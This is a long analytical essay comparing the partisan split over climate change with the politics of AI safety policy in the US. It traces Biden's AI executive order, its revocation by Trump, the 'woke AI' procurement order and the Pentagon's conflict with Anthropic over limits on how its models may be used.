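Perhaps the parties would have split no matter who raised the issue first, because climate policy costs some people far more than others. Egan and Mullin point out that Republican voters are concentrated in jobs and places that depend on carbon-intensive industries. The usual remedies are taxes and regulation, which have long divided Americans by ideology. On this view, industry and the conservative movement made use of a division that already existed.

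The best evidence that material interests mattered comes from Democrats who broke with their party. In 2009, more than one in six House Democrats voted against a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. Much of the resistance came from members who represented carbon-intensive areas or had close ties to labor. Democrats later lost many of these seats and won others with many educated professionals, whose livelihoods depend less on fossil fuels. Some of the growing unity within each party therefore arose because the parties came to represent different places, without any individual changing position.

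Material interests don't easily explain when the parties split. Oil workers had the same interests in 1988, when Reagan's party supported international action. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* raises a similar objection to ideology as an explanation, since Republicans already favored small government in the 1980s. A defender of the material account could answer that agreement was easy until someone proposed a costly remedy, as Clinton did in 1993. Solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem when one dislikes the proposed remedy, would also predict a split at that point.

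Interests also do not explain some of what Republicans do now. Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, all solidly Republican, had 38 percent of the country's clean-power capacity when Egan and Mullin wrote, but leading Republicans still sided with fossil fuels. Republican counties also face greater risks from flood and fire. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis committed billions of dollars to flood protection and wetlands, but he blocked measures to cut emissions and avoided any mention of climate change.

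### Evolution and other countries

Comparing climate change with another dispute about science, and the United States with other countries, helps show how much party leaders matter. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared climate change with evolution, since many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus on each. If conservatives simply distrusted science, the same people should doubt both for similar reasons.

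Political messages seem to affect Americans' doubts about climate change more than their doubts about evolution. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. A national survey experiment suggested that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing consensus in Congress about evolution would make no difference. People can reject a scientific finding for years without politicians telling them to, as some have with evolution, and in such cases changing the politicians' message would not help.

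In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Conservative values alone therefore did not lead well-informed people to doubt the science, but those values may have made conservatives ready to accept doubts once party leaders expressed them.

Teaching people more about the climate would not close the partisan gap. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) used Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seemed to sort themselves by party only as they acquired information and became familiar with cues from party elites. In Pew's 2026 survey, 90 percent of Democrats with a postgraduate degree say people are the main cause of warming, compared with 63 percent of those with no more than a high school education. Among Republicans, the figure is about one in five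 at every education level, and those with postgraduate degrees are the most likely to attribute warming to natural patterns.

Tesler also found that the United States was the only nation where interest in politics significantly predicted both conservatives' skepticism and liberals' belief. Other countries also have conservatives and people who follow the news, so these alone cannot produce the American split. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* notes that environmentalism is not partisan in France or South Korea, though both have fierce party conflict, and concludes that Americans could have avoided the split by choosing different allies. A French reader objected in the comments that France's mainstream right holds roughly the same positions as Joe Biden, so the country has no counterpart to the Republican Party. If so, the contrast may come from which parties a country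 has and have little to do with which allies environmentalists chose.

Tesler's evidence strongly supports the view that elites drove the division, but it does not show which elites, because conservatives who followed the news heard both Republican skeptics and Democratic campaigners in the same reports.

### Four months of the Green New Deal

The split over warming took decades, but support for a particular policy can collapse much faster. In late 2018, Abel Gustafson of Yale University and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 registered voters about the Green New Deal, which 82 percent had never heard of. The researchers described the plan as providing clean electricity within ten years, better infrastructure and training for new jobs, and 81 percent then supported it, including 92 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans (Courthouse News, 2019).

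The description named no party, and the researchers already expected Republican support to fall once voters connected the plan with Democrats, according to DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019). Two Democrats, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey, introduced it in Congress in February 2019, and the Senate blocked it in March. When the researchers surveyed about 1,100 other voters around the start of April, the share who had heard of the plan had risen from 17 to 58 percent, according to Axios' *The state of the Green New Deal* (2019).

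Democrats' support stayed about the same. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* gave the figures for Republicans.

| Republican voters | Support in December 2018 | Support in April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 75% | 64% | −11 |
| Conservative | 57% | 32% | −25 |
| Watch Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% | −32 |
| Watch Fox News less often | 71% | 56% | −15 |

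Opponents of the Green New Deal had heard more about it than supporters had. In April, 38 percent of conservative Republicans said they knew "a lot" about the plan, compared with 17 percent of liberal Democrats. Among voters who had heard a lot, 96 percent of Democrats supported it and only 4 percent of Republicans did, according to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal?*.

It is unclear how much Fox News contributed to the drop in Republican support for the plan. The channel broadcast more prime-time segments on the plan before the Senate vote than CNN and MSNBC combined, and its commentators claimed that the plan would abolish airplanes and steak. But viewers choose to watch Fox, and regular viewers may follow politics more closely and have heard the same criticism elsewhere. Support also fell by 15 points among Republicans who seldom watched the channel. The drop does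 not prove that voters followed a party cue either, because much of the early support was a response to an attractive one-paragraph description, and some Republicans may have changed their minds when they learned about the rest of the package.

McConnell's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the label. In early 2021, 1,203 residents of the rural West rated a plan to cut greenhouse gases, build infrastructure and put millions of people to work. Some read the same description with the name "Green New Deal" added. The name alone lowered support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, or 9.1 percentage points by McConnell's conversion. Republicans' support fell by 0.93 points, while the smaller drop among Democrats was not statistically significant. Adding a sentence about local droughts, wildfires and heat waves did not clearly reduce the effect.

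Most of the disagreement existed without the name, however. Without it, Democrats rated the policy 6.2 on average and Republicans 3.2. With it, the averages were 6.0 and 2.4, so the gap grew from 3.0 points to 3.6. By 2021, rural Republicans may have been able to tell whose idea the policy was from the words "greenhouse gases" alone. The survey's response rate was only 0.9 percent, which limits what it can show about rural voters in general.

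According to McConnell, earlier research had found that adding affordable housing, a higher minimum wage or a jobs guarantee to a climate policy made it more popular. Advocates therefore had evidence for bundling these causes, but it could not show what would happen once opponents had given the bundle a reputation.

### Where the analogy to AI holds and where it fails

The Green New Deal most closely matches AI safety's present position. Testing rules for AI models are new to most voters, and a poll that describes them favorably and names no sponsor resembles the survey of December 2018. Bipartisan support in such a poll is weak evidence of what would happen if party leaders began to fight over the rules. But the Green New Deal was unusually easy to attack because it had a famous sponsor and a vast program, and a hostile television network would have much less to say about a narrow bill on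 testing.

A carbon tax threatens the livelihoods of miners and oil workers and raises the price of fuel for nearly everyone, whereas rules for frontier AI put most of their direct costs on a few very large companies. No big group of Republican voters depends on those companies the way West Virginia has depended on coal. If Egan and Mullin are right that climate denial served the interests of the party's own voters, Republican politicians have less reason to resist AI safety rules than climate policy. That could change if voters came to believe that the rules would cost them jobs or give China an advantage.

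Climate change and AI also differ in how quickly harm appears. Marshall describes climate change as dispersed and slow-moving, with no enemy who intends harm, so people are free to supply their own villain. Zeitzoff, in *Let Us Cook*, adds that the public can't feel the benefit of cutting emissions today, because the cuts only reduce future warming. Some AI disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, would be sudden and have an obvious cause. Even the debut of a powerful model, Mythos, seems to have changed Trump's policy. Other AI dangers, such as a gradual loss of human control, could be as hard to see as a slow rise in temperature.

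Visible harm may also come too late to bring the parties together. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 61 percent of Americans said that the effects of global warming had already begun, but only 6 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about it, the lowest share on record. A serious AI incident would probably do more to unite the parties if it happened before they had taken opposite sides, because once they had, each could blame the other for it.

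The AI industry's party ties are less settled than the fossil fuel industry's became. Gage's "Tech Right" opposes regulation, but employees of AI companies were among the early advocates of safety rules. Fossil fuel companies had no comparable group calling for limits on their main product. This division makes a single industry campaign for one party less likely, but the division may not last. Fossil fuel companies favored Republicans only slightly when the Global Climate Coalition formed in 1989, and their lobbying later favored the party overwhelmingly.

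## Did ties to the Biden administration turn Republicans against AI safety?

Climate change took more than a decade to divide the parties, but President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. People who blame early entrants for making AI safety partisan usually have this episode in mind. Researchers and funders worried about catastrophic risk took their ideas to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them, and Republicans promised to repeal the result. The ties are well documented, but it is much harder to show that they caused Republicans to reject the policy.

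### Money, fellows and White House posts

Much of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and considers AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. In October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed his AI order, Politico traced the foundation's grants in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

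| Recipient | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 | Research on technology and security |
| RAND, a large think tank | $5.5 million in April 2023, $10 million in May 2023 | Research on AI risk and biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | Organized a 2023 letter warning of extinction from AI |
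| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | Pays technology fellows who work in government and think tanks |

By then, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries, through Horizon, of more than a dozen AI fellows working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows outside institutions to pay people on loan to the government.

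Several people moved between these institutions and the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior technology posts there from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND. According to government records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used the 1970 law to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Jeff Alstott, who worked alongside Matheny in the White House, also went to RAND. The AI Safety Institute, the new federal testing body, recruited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for putting the chance of an AI catastrophe very high. The Daily Beast covered his appointment in *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

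RAND also helped write the order. Days before Biden signed it, Matheny told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The extent of RAND's contribution is disputed. A RAND spokesperson described it as initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and others had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, which covers safety testing. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, later pointed out in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) that all six recommendations in Alstott's September 2023 Senate testimony were in the order.

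The evidence on political donations is thinner. Moskovitz announced in 2016 that he would give $20 million to help defeat Trump, and any Republican could easily have found this out. Cruz's letter also accused the leaders of these organizations and companies of funding Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, but it cited a comparison of Harris's platform with Biden's and a radio report on Silicon Valley donors in general. More recently, Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that wealthy AI safety advocates have given heavily to the congressional campaign of Bores, the New York Democrat behind the RAISE Act. Those donations came too late to explain anything Republicans did in 2024.

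### Republicans in the same network

Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, by the Washington Examiner's count. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, also hosted fellows. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted one, later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. When Alstott sent other advocates a plan for licensing advanced AI in April 2023, he said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

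Some Republicans were also receptive to the message. After hearing Alstott and other witnesses, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican close to Trump's wing of the party, proposed a licensing scheme with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had three senators leading on AI legislation, and two of them were Republicans. Outside Congress, Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The following year he became one of Trump's largest donors.

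The first complaints about the network didn't come from the right either. The critics in Politico's report included a co-author of Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a former Democratic congressman. They objected that the money came from people with stakes in AI companies and that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) summarized the story as one of covert influence by an organization with ties to leading AI firms. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described the same organization as "left-wing billionaire-backed."

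So the early entrants were not a Democratic operation, although their main funder opposed Trump. But the public saw Joe Biden sign an executive order and would not have noticed a fellow in a Republican senator's office.

### What the Biden AI order did

The order takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register. Its main catastrophic-risk provisions are in Section 4 and apply to models it calls dual-use foundation models. These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and are highly skilled at tasks that threaten security or public health. The White House's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

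Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. He directed the Commerce Department to make companies that were developing such models, or planned to, report three kinds of information:

- their training activities and how they protected them from attack;
- who held the model's weights, the parameter values that anyone needs to run a copy, and how the company secured them;
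- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about them.

Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters, with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in just under 12 days.

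Biden also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for red-teaming within 270 days. The AI Safety Institute opened inside NIST in November 2023 and took on much of the testing work. None of this required companies to get a license to release a model. Even if a company reported that its model made bioweapons easier to build, the order would not have stopped the release.

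Other sections had different purposes. Section 6 called for a report on AI and the labor market and for guidance to employers, written in consultation with unions. Section 7 directed the Justice Department to coordinate action against discrimination by automated systems. A passage on energy called for AI tools for "an equitable clean energy economy". In the opening principles, Biden tied AI policy to his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights" and cited his earlier order on racial equity.

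Most of these provisions can be separated from Section 4, but not all of them. The order defines red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as dangerous behavior, so the term that governed tests for bioweapons also covered tests for bias. Bundling the two in one definition made the testing rules easier to attack as rules about speech.

### From a rally in Iowa to a new name

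Trump almost immediately promised to cancel the order on his first day in office. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he made that promise and also pledged to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", as Lovelace (2024) reported in the Washington Times. The pledge was about censorship, not bioweapons or testing.

In July 2024, the Republican Party used the economy chapter of its platform to promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order, which it said "hinders AI Innovation" and forces "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the people developing it. The party said it would instead support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Delegates at the convention were less hostile to AI rules than the platform was. Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024) reported that many Republicans at the convention wanted a future Trump administration to address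 privacy, misinformation and AI's effects on workers.

Cruz's letter to Matheny, which followed in September, is the clearest case of a senior Republican using the early entrants' ties against the policy. Cruz cited Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, Matheny's seat on a trust that oversees Anthropic, and the Horizon fellowships. He called NIST's work "woke AI 'safety' standards" and described Section 4 as a plan to control speech. This looks like a misreading, since Section 4 covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, but Cruz could quote Vice President Harris in support of it. At the first global summit on AI safety, she had spoken of AI's existential threats and listed disinformation among the greatest threats to democracy.

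On 20 January 2025, Trump signed an order revoking 78 of Biden's actions. Biden's AI order was 59th on the list, between one on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The White House justified the revocations in the opening section of Trump's order by attacking diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", without mentioning AI.

Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI, rather than cancelling all of it.

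Federal agencies then began dropping the word "safety". In March 2025, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partner scientists, according to the German Marshall Fund. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

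### What ended, what survived and what came back

Lutnick's announcement was more moderate than his quotation. CAISI would stay inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Most of this was already the old institute's work. New tasks included assessing rival countries' AI systems and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, was relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its spokesperson, MacKenzie, wrote that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name and credited support from both parties.

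| Function under Biden | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on the largest models and their test results | Ended. In 2026, Trump introduced voluntary government access to some models before release |
| Voluntary testing by the AI Safety Institute | Survived at CAISI |
| Risk rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Survived in revised memos, some of whose wording mirrors Biden-era policy |
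| International network of AI safety institutes | Survived, without "safety" in its name |
| Directives on equity, civil rights and labor | Ended as presidential instructions. Existing civil rights and labor laws still apply |

The voluntary access scheme differs from the old rule in more than being optional. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under Biden, the Commerce Department collected the information, which included details about biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

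The Trump administration's choices about what to keep and drop from Biden's AI policy suggest which parts it disliked. Its July 2025 action plan told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the plan also recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guide to managing AI risk. Biden's critics had treated all of this as one policy, but once in office they treated its parts separately.

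### Did the association with Biden cause the opposition?

The Republican platform offers some evidence that they did, since it names Biden and calls the ideas in his AI order left-wing. The timing fits too. In September 2023, Republican senators were co-writing AI bills and expressing alarm about the risks. By December, the party's leading presidential candidate had promised to cancel the order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who blamed the order for derailing work in Congress, called the platform "an unsurprising backlash" to a president who tried "to go at it alone" in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

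Thierer's complaint, however, is about procedure. A bill with the same content and Democratic sponsors might have fared better if Republicans resented Biden for bypassing Congress, but not if they objected to Biden himself.

The timing of Republican opposition is also weaker evidence of a Biden effect than it looks. Before October 2023, there was no federal testing rule for Republicans to oppose. Biden's name, the reporting duty and the equity provisions all arrived on the same day, so opposition to any of them would have begun at the same time.

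The platform's wording has a similar problem because it combines an objection to regulation ("Hinders AI Innovation") with an objection to the content or the people behind it ("Radical Leftwing ideas"). The objection to regulation does not depend on Biden. Cutting regulation was the first promise in the same chapter, and Trump had signed his own AI order in 2019, directing agencies to reduce barriers to the technology.

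The president cancelled 78 actions in one afternoon, including the order of succession at the Department of Agriculture, and may not have thought about any of them. Revoking policies because a predecessor made them is exactly the risk described in the argument from early ties. The mass revocation therefore supports the idea that Biden's signature put the policy in danger, but it gives little reason to think that Republicans had turned against AI safety as such.

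Trump's first-day list included only 67 of the roughly 160 executive orders Biden signed. It left out an order Biden issued six days before leaving office, directing agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers. Trump kept that order until July 2025, when he replaced it with his own. Of Biden's two AI orders, only the one Trump revoked on his first day constrained AI companies. This suggests that content mattered as well as Biden's name, although it is a single comparison and Trump had publicly promised to cancel only the older order.

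Industry pressure could explain that pattern. By the summer of 2024, prominent technology investors were backing Trump, and some of his allies had drafted an order to remove AI rules they considered burdensome and launch military AI projects. The Daily Herald reported that the leader of a lobbying group with money from investor Peter Thiel's venture firm was also preparing an executive order. A later example of such influence came in May 2026, when Trump postponed signing a broader version of his testing order, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

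The industry was divided, though. The largest AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to Biden, and Cruz attacked the order for protecting those same companies from competitors. The lobbying account fits venture investors and start-ups best, but the timing fits poorly even for them, since Trump made his pledge months before most of these investors endorsed him.

Other governments retreated from AI safety without a Democratic president to react against. Kraus points out that France had proposed extending the European Union's AI law to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules for them. By then, France had a promising AI company, Mistral, whose co-founder warned that heavy compliance costs could kill it. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a major state AI law in 2024 but supported a federal moratorium on such laws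 a year later. Commercial interest and fear of falling behind can evidently produce such a retreat without partisan feeling. Kraus still considers Trump's influence the chief cause of the international shift, so these cases show only that other causes existed.

The claim about Biden's endorsement is also separate from the claim about funding and staff. Trump's pledge and the Republican platform attacked Biden and the left but did not mention RAND, Open Philanthropy or effective altruism. Cruz did use those ties, but ten months after the order and two months after his party had promised to repeal it, so they added an argument against an order Republicans already opposed. Even if RAND had contributed nothing, an order with the same provisions and Biden's signature would probably still have been revoked.

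The association with Biden probably made repeal quicker and more certain, and it led to the policy being renamed. The reporting mandate would have been at risk under any Republican president committed to deregulation. Voluntary testing survived even though it began under Biden, which is hard to explain if his involvement had made the whole subject unacceptable to Republicans.

### Evidence that could settle it

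A survey experiment could separate the effect of Biden's name from dislike of regulation. Researchers would describe the same testing rule to Republicans, attribute it to Biden, Trump or no one, and separately vary whether companies had to comply. Biden's name should lower support even for the voluntary version if association with him is the cause, whereas an objection to regulation should lower support for the mandatory version no matter who proposed it. Researchers could also include or omit the civil rights provisions to measure how combining them with the testing rule affects support.

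That would show how voters react now, but politicians made the decisions in 2023 and 2024. To study those decisions, researchers could count how many Republicans sponsored bills on frontier-model testing before and after Biden's October 2023 order, and compare the trend with AI bills on subjects the order didn't cover. A drop in the first group only would suggest that the order was the cause. Drafts and correspondence from the Trump campaign would help even more, since they could show who asked for the pledge and what reasons they gave.

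Republican state legislators have sponsored about as many bills on developers' transparency as Democrats have, long after Biden's order. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the association with Biden either was weak or had little effect outside Washington.

### Was the opposition lasting?

AI safety advocates have argued about this among themselves since at least mid-2025. One view is that the Biden administration created lasting Republican opposition to an issue that had been close to neutral simply by beginning to carry out the advocates' technocratic proposals, whether or not the advocates themselves behaved like partisans.

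Others thought Republicans were only weakly against whatever Biden had supported, and that advocates could overcome this opposition one issue at a time. They cited congressional Republicans' interest in protecting AI whistleblowers. One advocate who had met with Republican staffers in 2025 reported that they were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. The advocate's account is weak evidence, because staffers have reason to be polite to visitors, but CAISI's testing work survived and pre-release access returned, which is consistent with it.

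The same advocates disagreed about whether the order had been worth pursuing. Critics said supporters should have insisted on sponsors from both parties, which an executive order cannot have. They also thought the order improved safety too little to justify the political damage, since it required companies to report dangers but not to do anything further. Its defenders replied that Congress was unlikely to act soon, that the order made safety testing more prominent inside the companies, and that a company has a motive to fix a problem it must disclose.

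By 2026, some advocates doubted that the early choices had mattered much. They expected AI safety to become partisan by 2028 because AI was becoming more important to voters, and in a two-party system the parties tend to take opposite sides on anything voters care about. They advised passing what they could while few voters were paying attention. If they are right, keeping away from the Biden White House would at most have delayed the split, and advocates would have lost their best chance in those years to get a federal testing rule.

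## How did AI safety come to be called woke?

Complaints that AI safety is "woke" continued after Trump repealed Biden's AI order. The word began as praise for people alert to racial injustice, and conservatives now use it as an insult for progressive views on race, gender and speech. A rule about testing models for bioweapons has nothing to do with those views, but it could be called woke partly because the AI industry had long used the word "safety" for three kinds of work.

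### One word for three kinds of work

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how "AI safety" came to have several meanings. Researchers began to use the term in the 2010s because they worried that an advanced system might develop goals hostile to humanity. As police forces, lenders and employers started to use AI, ethics specialists warned about programs that misjudge people because of their skin color or gender. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies also had to deal with chatbots that repeated the lies and hatred in their training data.

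| Kind of work | A failure it should prevent | Usual objection from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | A model guides a novice through making a bioweapon | It slows American companies and protects the largest ones |
| Reducing bias | Hiring software marks down women | It favors some groups over others |
| Limiting offensive or false output | A chatbot repeats a conspiracy theory about vaccines | It lets companies and officials censor speech |

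Companies often do all three with the same tools. Retraining a large model to stick to the facts would have taken months and a lot of money, so they added guardrails, which are patches that steer a finished model away from certain answers. A guardrail can stop a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen or from telling a racist joke. Someone who resents being refused may see both refusals as a company deciding what people may know.

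### The Gemini images

In February 2024, people who asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of historical figures got a female pope, Founding Fathers who weren't white, and Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google apologized and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where that made no sense.

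The complaint predated the Gemini episode. At his Iowa rally about two months earlier, Trump had promised to ban AI censorship. But Gemini's pictures gave critics examples that anyone could check against a history book.

According to Axios, Elon Musk led an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of guardrails against racist, antisemitic and other offensive output. He told an audience at the Milken Institute in 2024 that AI "should not be taught to lie", even when the truth is politically incorrect. People who think censorship is more dangerous than hate speech can call removing guardrails a kind of safety, though Axios notes that Musk has restricted users of his own platform, X, who criticized him. Musk had also signed the 2023 pause letter, so a person can evidently fear runaway AI and still oppose guardrails on speech.

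The dispute spread to catastrophic-risk policy because the Biden AI order and NIST's guidance covered bias as well as dangerous capabilities. This overlap let Senator Cruz call NIST's safety standards as a whole "woke" seven months after the Gemini episode.

### The "woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025, Trump turned the complaint about "woke" AI into federal purchasing policy with an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order targets "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it defines to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating who appears in a model's output, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

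The preamble gives three examples without naming a company. One model, evidently Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models, the kind behind chatbots, that meet two principles:

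- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admits uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the developer does not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

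The order is milder than its title suggests. A vendor can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid asking for model weights. Trump told officials to allow for technical limits and to make exceptions for national security systems. The order does not cover sales to the public, because Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

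The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to adopt procedures. During those months, the government took its harshest action yet against an AI vendor, Anthropic. It defended that action in court under supply-chain security law and did not rely on the two principles.

The order does not address catastrophic risk. It uses the phrase "existential threat" once, to describe the danger DEI supposedly poses to reliable AI. A model that helped a novice grow a pathogen could satisfy both of the order's principles. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319* notes that Trump signed the order alongside his AI action plan, which continued CAISI's security testing.

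### Anthropic's conflict with the administration

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, clashed with the administration over regulation before they clashed over weapons. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of stirring up fear to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors. He continued this line of attack in 2026, suggesting that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

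Sacks was mainly accusing Anthropic of self-interest, and he could have accused a company with any politics of the same thing. He also had interests of his own. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group, stresses his extensive investments in AI.

The larger conflict grew out of military contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where the military used them for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The early dates below come from a court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over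 Claude Supply Label* (2026).

- **January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refuses two days later.
- **27 February:** Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gives the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announces that he is designating the company a supply-chain risk.
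- **March:** The Treasury, State, and Health and Human Services departments drop Anthropic, as reported in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026).
- **August:** A federal judge in San Francisco strikes down one of two legal designations and blocks the government-wide ban.
- **September:** A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one.

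Anthropic had refused to allow two uses. The first was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, though he did not rule them out forever. He added that the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work on improving the models.

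The Pentagon denied wanting to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the story fake and blamed "leftists in the media", according to Common Dreams. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon still insisted on unlimited access. The two sides were therefore arguing over whether a supplier may impose limits that the law does not, more than over any planned operation.

Trump described the conflict differently, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and its people "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth promised that soldiers would never be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026).

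The industry did not split along the same lines. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Musk, whose competing chatbot stood to gain from the ban, wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and one of Amodei's fiercest rivals, defended Anthropic, as did Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, who called its limits "reasonable". More than 100 Google workers asked Google for similar limits, according to Fortune (2026).

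### Ideology or military use?

The dispute seems to have begun over military use. Hegseth's January instruction covered AI contracts in general, and Anthropic's two limits did not concern race, gender or offensive speech. Commanders also have a practical reason to worry about a supplier's restrictions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the September ruling of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views.

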